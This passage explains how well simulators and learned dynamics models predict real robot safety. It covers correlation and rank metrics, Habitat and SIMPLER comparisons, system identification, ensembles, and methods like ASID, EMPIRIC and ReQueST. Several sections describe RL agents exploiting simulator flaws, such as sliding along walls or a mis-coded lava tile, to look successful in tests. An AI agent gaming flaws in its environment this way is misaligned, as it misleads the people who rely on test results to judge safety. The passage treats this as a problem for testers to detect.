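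*Contact and friction* are hard to compute because small differences in where and how two surfaces touch can decide whether an object slips. When Li and colleagues simulated the Google Robot with PhysX, a widely used physics engine, one of its solvers let solid surfaces sink into each other during a grasp, so they switched solvers. They set objects' friction from typical values for the material, and often got the density by asking GPT-4 or searching Google. When they varied a can's mass and the friction of the gripper or drawers, policies' success rates changed by up to 15%.

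*Motors* also behave differently from their simulated counterparts. With the real controller's stiffness and damping values, the simulated arm failed to follow a recorded movement accurately and missed the can. The researchers fixed this by replaying recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the path of the hand with the real one. For positions, the error over $T$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}'_i \rVert,$$

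where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the real position of the hand at step $i$ and $\mathbf{x}'_i$ the simulated one. They added a similar term for rotation and searched for the stiffness and damping that made the total smallest. Engineers call this *system identification*. Afterwards the simulated arm picked up the can.

*Sensors* in a simulator can be perfect. Habitat gave its agents their exact position and heading, which no sensor provides indoors. When Kadian and colleagues estimated their robot's position from its wheels and motion sensors, the error averaged about 40 cm, and a run counted as a success only if it ended within half that distance of the goal. A laser scanner reduced the error to 7 cm.

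*Rendering*, or drawing what the camera would see, matters most for policies that learned from real images. Li and colleagues pasted real photographs behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects. The method works only for fixed cameras and doesn't reproduce shadows accurately.

The largest gap for safety may be the simulation of people. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, people and non-rigid objects are among the things that physics simulators struggle to reproduce. A person may pull a hand away as the gripper approaches, or reach for the same object. SIMPLER's tasks involve cans, drawers, vegetables and blocks but no people, so even a perfect realism score on those tasks would not show whether the robot is safe around hands.

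### Two ways to score the match

Researchers usually judge a robot simulator by running several policies both in it and on real hardware. Let $R_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ in reality and $S_i$ its success rate in simulation, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ over all the policies. The *Pearson correlation* is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}.$$

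It is 1 if the points $(S_i, R_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

Li and colleagues introduced a second measure, *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), to deal with two weaknesses of Pearson correlation. Pearson correlation penalises a simulator that puts policies in the right order but not on a straight line, and it can change drastically because of random noise when the policies perform about equally well. To calculate MMRV, take each policy, find all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and note the largest difference in real success rate among them. Then average these differences over all $N$ policies:

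$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the simulator orders the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 means that the simulator orders every pair correctly. Wrongly ordering two policies that perform almost equally well raises the MMRV only slightly.

Suppose a tester measures how often each of three policies finishes a task without an accident:

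| Policy | Real rate | Simulated rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The real rates differ from their average by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the simulated rates differ from their average by −0.01, 0 and 0.01. The numerator and denominator of $r$ are therefore both 0.002, so the correlation is exactly 1. The ranking is also right, so MMRV is 0. The simulator is perfect by both measures, yet every rate is wrong. For example, policy C has an accident in one in a hundred simulated runs but one in five real runs.

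If the simulator swapped the rates of B and C, $r$ would drop to 0.5. MMRV would be $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3$, or about 0.067, because B and C differ by 0.1 in reality.

Li and colleagues say they want to help developers choose between policies, which requires only the right order, and don't aim to reproduce real behaviour one for one. A safety tester usually needs to know whether policy C has few enough accidents to use at all, and neither measure shows this. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on testing surgical robots in a learned video model, adds a third measure, the *mean bias error*, which is the average of $S_i - R_i$. In the example it is 0.28, which makes the problem immediately visible.

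All three can miss rare dangers. If a person's hand is near the gripper in one run out of a thousand, and the simulator gets every such run wrong, the overall success rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Sliding along walls

Kadian and colleagues made one of the early careful comparisons of this kind. They set up cardboard obstacles in a room measuring 6.5 by 10 metres and scanned three layouts into the Habitat simulator. Each of their nine agents then travelled the same five routes three times per layout, both in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. Each agent ran the same code in both settings. The runs on the robot took 40.5 hours.

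With settings close to those of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. On a measure that gives more credit for shorter routes, the correlation was higher, at 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of agents were still ranked in the wrong order in simulation.

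One cause was that Habitat moved a simulated agent along a wall when it drove into one, whereas the real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between the agent's old and new positions, even if that line ran through the wall. Agents trained this way learned to shorten their routes by scraping round obstacles, and some of these routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route.

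The researchers then tried different simulator settings, with sliding on or off and with eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements. Turning sliding off and removing the random error gave the best match, raising the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the measure that rewards short routes, and reducing the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine agents and the same room that they used to calculate them. The best setting had no movement error, which is odd because the error model came from motion-capture measurements of the robot. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the model may not reflect real conditions.

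They write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" on a real robot, but the three agents trained with sliding had average scores of 0.64, 0.58 and 0.61 on the route-length measure in the real room, while the six trained without it averaged about 0.55. Those six were also trained with movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. The agents' reliance on sliding is clearer in a larger set of simulated buildings, where switching it off cut the three agents' scores from 0.66, 0.56 and 0.62 to 0.35, 0.32 and 0.36.

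### From SIMPLER to the simulators of 2026

Results looked much more encouraging by 2024, when Li and colleagues compared SIMPLER with real trials of six policies on three groups of Google Robot tasks. With matched backgrounds and textures, the correlation averaged 0.924 and MMRV 0.056. Developers had often judged such policies by how closely the policies predicted the actions in held-out recordings. In the same comparison, that method had a correlation of only 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

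SIMPLER also predicted which changes would reduce success most. In real tests, success fell by 4% on average when the table had an unfamiliar plain colour, and by 25% when it had an unfamiliar pattern. In SIMPLER, it fell by 2% and 24%.

These results depended on careful motor tuning and visual matching. When the researchers deliberately upset the tuning of the arm's motors, MMRV on the can task rose from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. On the drawer tasks, matching the background and drawer to the real scene but not the robot arm gave an MMRV of 0.142, worse than the 0.087 with no visual matching. Matching all three lowered MMRV to 0.050, although the gap between real and simulated success rates was still 0.136.

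The choice of policies affects these figures too. The six included one at the very beginning of training, which was bad at everything in both settings, and a few points far from the rest can produce a high correlation by themselves. SIMPLER's alternative method averages over many random backgrounds and lighting conditions instead of matching the real scene. On the can task, it achieved a correlation of 0.960 for all six policies. But take just the three that did best on the real robot:

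| Policy | Real successes out of 75 | Real rate | Simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 64 | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| RT-2-X | 68 | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| RT-1, 15% trained | 69 | 0.920 | 0.813 |

For these three, the correlation is −0.997, mostly because of noise, since the real results differ by at most five runs. Still, it means that a simulator can be very good at telling a competent policy from an untrained one without helping a developer choose between competent ones, which is the more likely choice before a release.

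Later comparisons have been less favourable to SIMPLER. *AutoEval* (2025), which automates trials on real robots, reports that SIMPLER's results agreed less well with human-run trials than its own did. The broadest recent test is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). VLA stands for *vision-language-action*, a type of policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers compared five such policies in three hand-built simulators and on real robots, using nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. They changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled, and calculated the correlation across the five policies for each kind of change:

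| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.241 | 0.701 | 0.672 |
| Layout | 0.858 | 0.420 | 0.865 |
| Wording | 0.987 | 0.086 | 0.722 |
| Object | 0.814 | not tested | 0.882 |
| Average correlation | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |
| Average MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

Which policy ranks best depends on the simulator. When the scene's appearance changed, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 policy ranked first on the real robots but fourth in VLA-Arena, and another policy, π0-FAST, ranked last on the real robots but second in VLA-Arena.

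The simulators also differ in which weaknesses they reveal. Unfamiliar objects reduced policies' performance the most on the real robots and in REALM, but in VLA-Arena the layout reduced it far more than the objects did. A tester who relied on VLA-Arena would have spent most of the effort on layout instead of objects.

SIMPLER's fall from 0.924 to 0.402 shows that a good score for one set of policies and tasks may not carry over to another. It isn't a failed replication, because the policies, tasks and robots all differ. The newer figures are also rough. Each policy had 45 real runs for each kind of change, five on each of nine tasks, so a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. With only five policies, two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation above 0.88 or below -0.88 about one time in twenty.

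Other 2026 work uses the same measures. *SimFoundry* (2026), which automates the building of simulated scenes, reports Pearson correlation and MMRV. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, calculates correlation over 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling tasks gives more data points but can inflate the correlation. If some tasks are easy and others hard in both settings, the correlation will be high even when the simulator results don't distinguish between the methods.

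As of October 2026, a well-built simulator can often rank robot policies in roughly the right order if someone has checked it against real trials of similar policies on similar tasks. The evidence for trusting its absolute rates is much weaker. The figures above also measure only task success, so a simulator that predicts whether a robot will open a drawer may still be wrong about how often the robot traps someone's fingers.

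### When training and testing share a flaw

If an agent has learned to depend on a flaw in its training simulator, it will pass a test in that simulator because the flaw is there too. Better graphics won't solve this problem.

Suppose a programmer, simulating the lava grid whose only opening is in row 4, mistakenly codes the lava tile at (3, 1) as floor. An agent trained in this simulator can learn to go along the top row and down the right-hand side, reaching the goal in nine actions. It succeeds every time the tester runs it in the same simulator, but on the real grid its second move takes it into the lava.

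An oracle planner doesn't help, because it searches in the same simulator. It will find the same route across the top row as the agent, and that route would destroy the robot. If lava really filled the opening in row 4 as well, the task would be impossible, but the planner would still report a safe plan. The test would then count an agent's refusal to cross the strip as a failure.

Training makes such flaws more likely to matter. A bug in a rarely reached part of a simulator may never affect a test, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, and over millions of attempts the agent has a good chance of finding any shortcut the bug creates. In Habitat with sliding on, for example, the agents that had learned to scrape along walls looked excellent, and more tests with the same setting would only have strengthened that impression. A planner can exploit a flaw in the same way without any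 training, because it searches for any route to the goal.

A policy trained only on real demonstrations has had no chance to learn a simulator's flaws, so a purpose-built test simulator has an advantage over a training simulator, although its images may be less familiar to the agent. The advantage disappears if developers then train the policy on the test simulator. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, a small amount of extra training in REALM raised the average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved MMRV to 0.015. The researchers warn that too much extra training can make a policy fit fixed movements and hide how well it copes with change. Even a little could teach the policy REALM's flaws, and the tested policy is no longer quite the one that learned from real data alone. Choosing among many versions of a policy by their simulated scores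 carries a milder form of the same risk, because it favours versions that happen to benefit from a flaw.

### Changing the simulator

A tester who reuses the training simulator can vary its parameters during the test. Changing the floor's friction, for example, will show whether an agent succeeds only at the exact friction it had in training. Li and colleagues found that their rankings held under plausible changes to mass and friction, which is some evidence that the rankings didn't depend on the exact values.

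However, testers can vary only what the simulator already represents, and they have to think of varying it. Adding more movement error would not have stopped Habitat's agents from sliding, because sliding came from a rule about collisions. The researchers added sliding to the settings they varied after they investigated the simulator's poor match with the real robot and discovered the problem. Careless variation can also make a simulator less accurate. SIMPLER's method of averaging over random scenes had a correlation of 0.778, compared with 0.924 for its method of matching the real scene.

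Running the agent in a second simulator is a stronger test, because an independently written program is unlikely to contain the same typing error. In the lava example, a second grid in which (3, 1) is lava would expose the problem at once. But the two simulators may make the same simplification. Kadian and colleagues note that MINOS and DeepMind Lab also have sliding on by default, and that sliding is common in simulators such as Gibson and AI2-THOR. An auditor who moved an agent from Habitat to any of these might well have seen it slide too.

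SIMPLER's check has this limitation. Li and colleagues repeated some of their tests in Isaac Sim, found a similarly strong correlation with real results, and concluded that the choice of simulator isn't critical for mostly rigid objects. But Isaac Sim and SAPIEN, SIMPLER's usual simulator, both use the PhysX physics engine. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the software around the engine, but it is much weaker evidence that the engine handles contact correctly.

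When two simulators disagree, at least one is wrong, but you can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The disagreement is most useful for deciding where a few real trials would be worth the expense.

Testers can also search for the flaws directly. In a 2020 study of agents trained in simulation, Ramakrishnan and others define a *blind spot* as a situation where the agent makes mistakes because its picture of the world lacks a feature that matters in reality. For example, two situations may look identical to the agent although only one is dangerous. The researchers collect demonstrations or corrections from someone who knows the right action, and use them to train a second model that predicts where else the agent is likely to go wrong. The agent can then ask for help in those situations.

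This can find errors that no test inside the simulator would show, because the feedback comes from outside it. But it needs an expert who recognises a dangerous action, and enough real experience to include some examples of the flaw. Both are hardest to get when the agent is dangerous. In the real drawer trials for SIMPLER, operators stopped testing the least-trained version of RT-1 after two runs because it might have damaged the robot, so its published success rate of zero on those tasks is based on two runs.

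## How is a dynamics model learned from recorded interaction?

To build a learned dynamics model, engineers record what happens after each action in the real environment, fit a function that predicts it, and apply the function repeatedly to simulate a whole run. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent using such a model in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. They write that their results hint that developers who lack a simulator could one day learn one from data and use it to check an agent before deployment.

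### Fitting a one-step predictor

A dynamics model is learned from a large set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A robot logged ten times a second yields 600 transitions a minute. Zhu distinguishes between models that learn regularities from passive observation, such as ordinary video, and action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to a given action. The log has to include the actions because only an action-conditioned model can predict what would happen if the agent did one thing rather than another.

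The recordings also have to include the failures that a safety tester most needs to predict. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* that agents which learn a dynamics model usually fit it to their own attempts, which cluster around good behaviour. Recordings of these attempts may leave out those failures.

The simplest way to fit the model is to minimise the *mean squared error* over the $N$ recorded transitions:

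$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_{i+1} - \hat{x}_{i+1} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{x}_{i+1} = x_i + \Delta t \, f_\theta(x_i, u_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the state, $u_i$ the action, $\Delta t$ the length of a time step and $\theta$ the adjustable numbers in a neural network $f_\theta$. The network predicts the change in the state rather than the next state, which gives more stable predictions over long runs. Velocities are often about ten times larger than positions, so engineers usually divide each variable's squared error by its variance in the data. Otherwise the network would fit the velocities closely and the positions poorly.

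An alternative is to predict a probability distribution. For each variable, the network returns a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, and training maximises the likelihood of the recorded data. For a normal distribution, this means minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \frac{\big(x_{i+1} - \mu_\theta(x_i,u_i)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma_\theta(x_i,u_i)^2} + \log \sigma_\theta(x_i,u_i) \right].$$

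An error adds more to the loss where $\sigma_\theta$ is small, and the logarithm penalises a network that makes $\sigma_\theta$ large everywhere. The standard deviation can represent randomness in the environment, such as a wheel that sometimes slips, but it doesn't reliably show where there is too little data to support a prediction.

### A cart on a wet floor

Suppose a cart can either coast or brake, and a log from a dry floor contains three braking steps of 0.1 seconds each. The speed fell from 3.00 to 2.39 metres per second, from 2.00 to 1.42, and from 1.00 to 0.39. In the simplest model, braking removes the same amount of speed, $b$, in every step. The value of $b$ that minimises the squared error is the average of 0.61, 0.58 and 0.61, which is 0.60. The typical remaining error is 0.014 metres per second, so the model fits this log closely. In the model, coasting leaves the speed unchanged,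 and the distance to the wall shrinks in each step by the average speed times 0.1 seconds.

The cart starts 3 metres from a wall at 3 metres per second and has to stop within half a metre of it without touching it. The agent's policy is to coast until the wall is less than a metre away and then brake. To test the agent, a program runs this policy with the fitted model in place of a simulator. In this run, the agent coasts for seven steps, brakes for five and stops 15 cm from the wall.

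An oracle planner uses the same model but chooses the actions itself. It might try coasting for six steps and then braking, which stops the cart 45 cm from the wall. So according to the model, the task is possible and the agent does it safely.

Now someone mops the floor. Braking really removes only 0.20 metres per second per step, but the model still predicts 0.60:

| | Model fitted to the dry floor | Real wet floor |
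|---|---|---|
| Braking distance from 3 m/s | 0.75 m | 2.25 m |
| Agent: coast seven steps, then brake | Stops 0.15 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 2.3 m/s |
| Planner: coast six steps, then brake | Stops 0.45 m from the wall | Hits the wall at 2.0 m/s |
| Coast one step, then brake | Stops 1.95 m from the wall | Stops 0.45 m from the wall |

The task is still possible on the wet floor, but the cart has to brake much earlier. More dry-floor recordings would have made the estimate of 0.60 more precise, but they would not have revealed the need to brake earlier.

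The log also contains no crashes, so nothing in the fitted model stops the cart at the wall. If the cart brakes too late, its predicted distance from the wall becomes negative. Here the tester can easily add a rule that a distance of zero or less is a crash, because distance is one of the model's variables.

### Ensembles, longer training sequences and images

To find out where a model lacks data, engineers train an *ensemble*, which is a set of networks that start from different random values and process the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar where the data are plentiful and may differ elsewhere.

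Suppose the cart has a moisture sensor that read 0 throughout the dry-floor log and reads 1 on the wet floor. Each network now predicts a speed loss of $b + cw$, where $w$ is the sensor reading. Because $w$ was always 0 in the log, $c$ had no effect on the training error, so each network keeps its initial $c$. If three networks started with −0.3, 0 and 0.2, they all predict a loss of 0.60 on a dry floor, but 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80 on a wet one. The agent hits the wall in the first network's rollout and stops in time in the other two. The tester can tell from this disagreement that wet-floor data is needed, though the true wet-floor loss of 0.20 lies outside the range of the three predictions.

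Without the moisture sensor, all three networks would predict 0.60 on the wet floor too, and the ensemble would give no warning. An ensemble can reveal missing data only if the model's input distinguishes the new situation from the old ones.

In experiments by Lutter and colleagues, ensemble disagreement rose where one would expect, such as when a simulated leg touched the floor. Planning improved with larger ensembles, but gained little beyond five networks.

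In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so small errors can build up. A model trained one step at a time has received only recorded states as input. In *multi-step training*, the model starts from a recorded state and predicts $H$ steps in a row from its own outputs, and the error at every step is penalised. Lutter and colleagues found that training on three to five steps generally worked best, although their planner used predictions 19 to 125 steps ahead. With longer training sequences, prediction error kept falling, but planning results got worse on some tasks. They conclude that low prediction error doesn't show that a model is good for planning, so a tester shouldn't choose a model based on it alone.

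For some models, the researchers also added small random errors to the inputs during training. This teaches the network to correct a state that has drifted slightly away from what is physically possible, such as one where the ends of a rod have moved too far apart.

When the agent's observations are camera images, predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Engineers often train an *encoder*, a network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers called a *latent state*, and a *decoder* that turns the list back into an image. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. One image rarely shows how fast things are moving, so such models usually take several recent frames as input or keep a running memory. If the encoder discards a detail, such as a thin cable on the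 floor, the dynamics model can't take it into account.

### How well planning works in a learned model

Lutter and colleagues compared planning in learned models with planning in the true simulator on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, making a two-legged figure walk, and making a humanoid stand. For each task, they recorded 500 episodes at five stages of an agent's training, so the data ranged from random movements to skilled ones. This gave about one hour of data for the cart and five for the humanoid. They tuned the planner on the true simulator and used the same settings for the learned models.

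On four tasks, the planner did almost as well with the learned models as with the true simulator. On the humanoid task, every learned model failed, and the planner found actions that made the predicted humanoid float in mid-air.

The four successes came under favourable conditions. The networks received the full state without sensor noise, and the data included skilled attempts at the task. The score was also based on task reward, so a model could score well and still mispredict how badly a fall would end.

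### Running an agent and a planner in a learned model

A tester can save and restore a state more easily in a learned model than in a physics engine, because the state is just a list of numbers, with no hidden contact forces to recover. The planner in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) uses this to build a tree of predicted latent states. It picks a state in the tree, tries an action, adds the predicted result as a new branch, and stops when a branch comes close enough to the latent state of a goal image. The model needs the last three frames as input, which the planner recovers by following the branch backwards.

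The planner was designed for cases with neither known equations nor a simulator, which makes it a good candidate for an oracle planner. In trials with a real robot that pushed a block, it solved 29 of 30 problems, compared with 23 for each of two common methods that repeatedly refine a batch of random action sequences. The gap was widest when the robot had to go round the block before pushing it. The planner solved 9 of those 10 problems, compared with 5 for the other methods.

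In these tests, the robot carried out only the first part of each plan, then took a new image and planned again, which corrected some of the model's errors. The results therefore don't show how often a single plan from the model would have worked. An oracle planner that has to answer before any real trial can't make such corrections.

Danger is harder to check for in Gao and colleagues' learned model than in a conventional planner, which tests every state for collisions. They note that their model offers no such check. It represents obstacles only implicitly, by predicting that the robot will not move into them. Its predictions might therefore look much the same whether the robot rams a cupboard or stops beside it. Using their planner for safety testing would require adding a separate way to recognise unsafe latent states.

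A planner can work directly with latent states, but a tested agent that expects camera images also needs a decoder to generate each predicted frame, and it will react to any errors in those frames. Changing the configuration is also difficult. A tester can start a rollout from a photograph of a new layout, but can't adjust the friction unless the recordings cover different levels of friction and include measurements of it.

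### Fitting the unknown parameters of a simulator

Engineers who can write most of a simulator need to learn only the missing parts from recorded data. In the cart example, they might know the laws of motion but not the friction coefficient $\mu$. They can estimate it without driving the cart toward the wall, by braking once from a harmless 1 metre per second in the middle of the wet floor. If the speed drops to 0.8 metres per second in 0.1 seconds, $\mu$ is about 0.2, and the simulator can then calculate that stopping from 3 metres per second takes 2.25 metres.

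*ASID* (Active Exploration for System Identification; Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of experiment for robot arms. It trains an exploration policy in a rough simulator, runs that policy in the real world for one episode, and fits the simulator's parameters to the recording, much as Li and colleagues tuned their simulated motors. It then trains a policy for the actual task in the corrected simulator.

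The exploration policy looks for actions whose results depend strongly on the unknown parameters. ASID measures this with the *Fisher information*. If each step adds normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the Fisher information of policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta,\pi) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{h} \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_h,a_h)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_h,a_h)^{\top}\right],$$

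where $f_\theta$ is the simulator's prediction and $\nabla_\theta f_\theta$ measures how much it changes when the parameters change. When the cart coasts, its predicted next speed doesn't depend on friction, so that step adds nothing. When it brakes, the prediction depends directly on friction.

In one real-world test, the robot had to balance a rod whose weight was unevenly distributed. ASID succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts. A policy trained on many random weight distributions, with no real-world exploration, failed all 9. In a shuffleboard task on a waxed surface, ASID landed the puck in the target zone in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10.

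Memmel and colleagues also compared their simulator with a fully learned model, a three-layer network trained on sets of 30 exploratory trajectories of a robot arm and several balls. On trajectories unlike those in the training data, the network predicted that a ball would move even when the arm never touched it. The simulator did not make this error because its equations keep a resting ball still until something pushes it.

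A network with so little data was likely to do badly. The comparison also took place in simulation, where the simulator had the right equations by construction. In the real world, ASID depends on some setting of the simulator's parameters matching reality. If a film of water lifts the cart's wheels off the floor at high speed, a test at 1 metre per second will give the wrong braking distance, however precisely it measures $\mu$.

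### Learning what a simulator leaves out

Adjusting a simulator's parameters isn't enough when it lacks a whole mechanism, such as glue that hardens or a fan that blows things over. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) to add the missing mechanism to an ordinary physics engine. They call the result a *residual world model* because the new code covers only what the engine leaves out.

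For example, two blocks with glue between them may separate in one attempt and stick together in another, although they look the same both times. No setting of mass or friction explains this. The agent can add code that tracks how long the blocks have been touching and joins them once that time passes a threshold. It then estimates the threshold by replaying recorded actions in the extended simulator and comparing the results with the recorded outcomes.

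The estimate remains uncertain, so EMPIRIC keeps a range of plausible parameter values and states. To judge a plan, it draws $K$ combinations from that range, simulates the plan with each, and calculates the share of simulations that succeed. An oracle planner could use the same method to report, for example, that a plan works under 95% of the plausible models, which is more informative than a yes or no.

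Liang and colleagues tested EMPIRIC in five simulated domains, with five runs in each. It solved all 25 runs, as did a version that received the correct dynamics from the start. An agent that had to write its own model without a base simulator solved 16, as did an agent that received no simulator at all. All four used the language model Claude Opus 5.

The Balloons domain is the most relevant to safety. The agent has to release balloons tied to a box so that the box settles at a given height, but a balloon that reaches the ceiling bursts. EMPIRIC solved all five runs. It solved three without its handling of uncertainty, and two without its parameter-fitting procedure. The five failures across those two reduced versions were all burst balloons. The base simulator doesn't include bursting, so the agent has to learn about it, and on training tasks it can start again after a burst. A tester whose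 robot works near people can't let it fail as freely to collect data.

On a real robot, EMPIRIC learned the force of a fan and the masses of two dominoes from two gusts of air. It predicted that one domino would slide 10.1 ± 2.3 cm, and the measured distance was 9.9 cm. This was a single demonstration, and the robot was given the shapes of all the objects in advance. The method also takes a lot of computing, with a median of 424 simulated rollouts and 107 minutes per run in the five simulated domains.

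### Labelling danger in imagined runs

People can recognise a dangerous situation when they are shown one, even if neither the equations nor the dangers are known in advance. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method from DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, that uses this ability to train agents rather than test them. An agent that learns by trial and error discovers that a state is unsafe only after it has been there. The account for a general audience, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), gives the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss.

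ReQueST starts by fitting a model of starting states and dynamics to recorded trajectories. A program then uses the model to generate imagined trajectories, and a user labels each transition as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of networks, the *reward model*, learns from these labels to predict the label of any new transition. The program generates more trajectories with the improved reward model, and the cycle continues until the user is satisfied. The final agent uses the dynamics model to plan and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

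Random trajectories would waste much of the user's time, so the program looks for four kinds that are likely to be informative:

- trajectories on which the networks in the reward model disagree most;
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which can expose bad behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good;
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger;
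- trajectories unlike any the user has already labelled.

For each kind, the program searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau),$$

where $J$ scores how well $\tau$ fits the description and $p_\phi(\tau)$ is its likelihood under the learned model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectories realistic. A small one permits stranger ones, which may be more informative or may make no sense to the user.

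In the main safety experiment, an agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It started at the lower left during training and at the upper right during the test. The real training runs never reached the trap, and agents trained by methods that used only those runs failed in 75% of tests. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

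Reddy and colleagues used simulated users in these experiments, which were programs that already had the correct labels. The navigation result is also weak evidence about the dynamics model, because it depended on setting $\lambda$ to zero, which let the method propose any position in the square, whether or not the agent could get there. Proposing such states is easy when a state is just two coordinates, but harder when the method has to generate a convincing image of the state, such as a robot at an unfamiliar cliff edge.

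### When the recordings contain no accidents

Collecting the recordings can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues used random actions to gather data for the dynamics model, and acknowledge that these may lead to unsafe states. They argue that developers can reuse one model for many tasks, so that they don't have to collect new data for each, or train it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

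Rahtz and colleagues tested the safe-demonstration approach with real people in a more complex setting. Their agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional virtual arena, which it saw through a first-person camera. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty paid contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, under instructions to avoid the edge, and recorded about 10 million frames. The researchers trained the dynamics model on these recordings to predict images. Contractors then spent ten more hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each one, which rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero when it came close to the edge.

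The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than that of a standard reinforcement-learning agent. The standard agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes.

Because of those mistakes, the dynamics model's training data included some falls. Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with an unsafe state, retrained the dynamics model, collected new curves and retrained the reward model. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original, so an agent can sometimes learn to avoid a danger without recordings of it.

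This worked because the contractors had also marked states near the edge as bad, and the agent learned to turn back before it could fall. Predicting whether a different agent would fall is harder. The model's predictions beyond the edge are only guesses, as they are for lava that no recorded robot has entered, and might show an agent hovering there or sliding back. A tester could still use the model by counting every close approach to the edge as a failure, but the test would then reject some agents that work near the edge without ever falling.

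Some dangers come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a very small change in the robot's state could lead to a broken cup. They suggest recording the robot as it drops plastic cups, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain ones. The model might well learn how a cup falls when the gripper opens. But plastic cups usually survive the landing, so the tester would still have to add a rule that porcelain cups break.

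## How do errors in a learned model distort a safety verdict?

In a rollout, each prediction starts from the one before, so a learned model that is nearly right at every step can still be badly wrong about how a run ends. The size of the final error depends on how long the run is and how strongly the environment magnifies small differences. The error is larger when a planner searches the model for a route to the goal.

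### From one step to a whole run

Suppose a robot tries to move forward on a slippery tile. In reality it moves with probability 0.7 and stays put with probability 0.3, but a learned model predicts 0.8 and 0.2. The two distributions overlap by 0.7 for moving and 0.2 for staying, or 0.9 in total. The remaining 0.1 is their *total variation distance*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = 1 - \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i).$$

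No event can differ in probability between the two distributions by more than this.

Let $e$ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality in any state the agent could reach. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows how such errors accumulate by tracking the overlap between the model and reality. Both start in the same state, so the overlap is initially 1. From any given state, they agree on at least a share $1-e$ of what happens next, so each step preserves at least that share of the overlap. After $T$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1-e)^T$.

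If a run that has failed counts as failed from then on, its state at step $T$ shows whether it failed along the way. The real and simulated failure probabilities therefore satisfy

$$|F_{\text{real}} - F_{\text{model}}| \le 1 - (1-e)^T.$$

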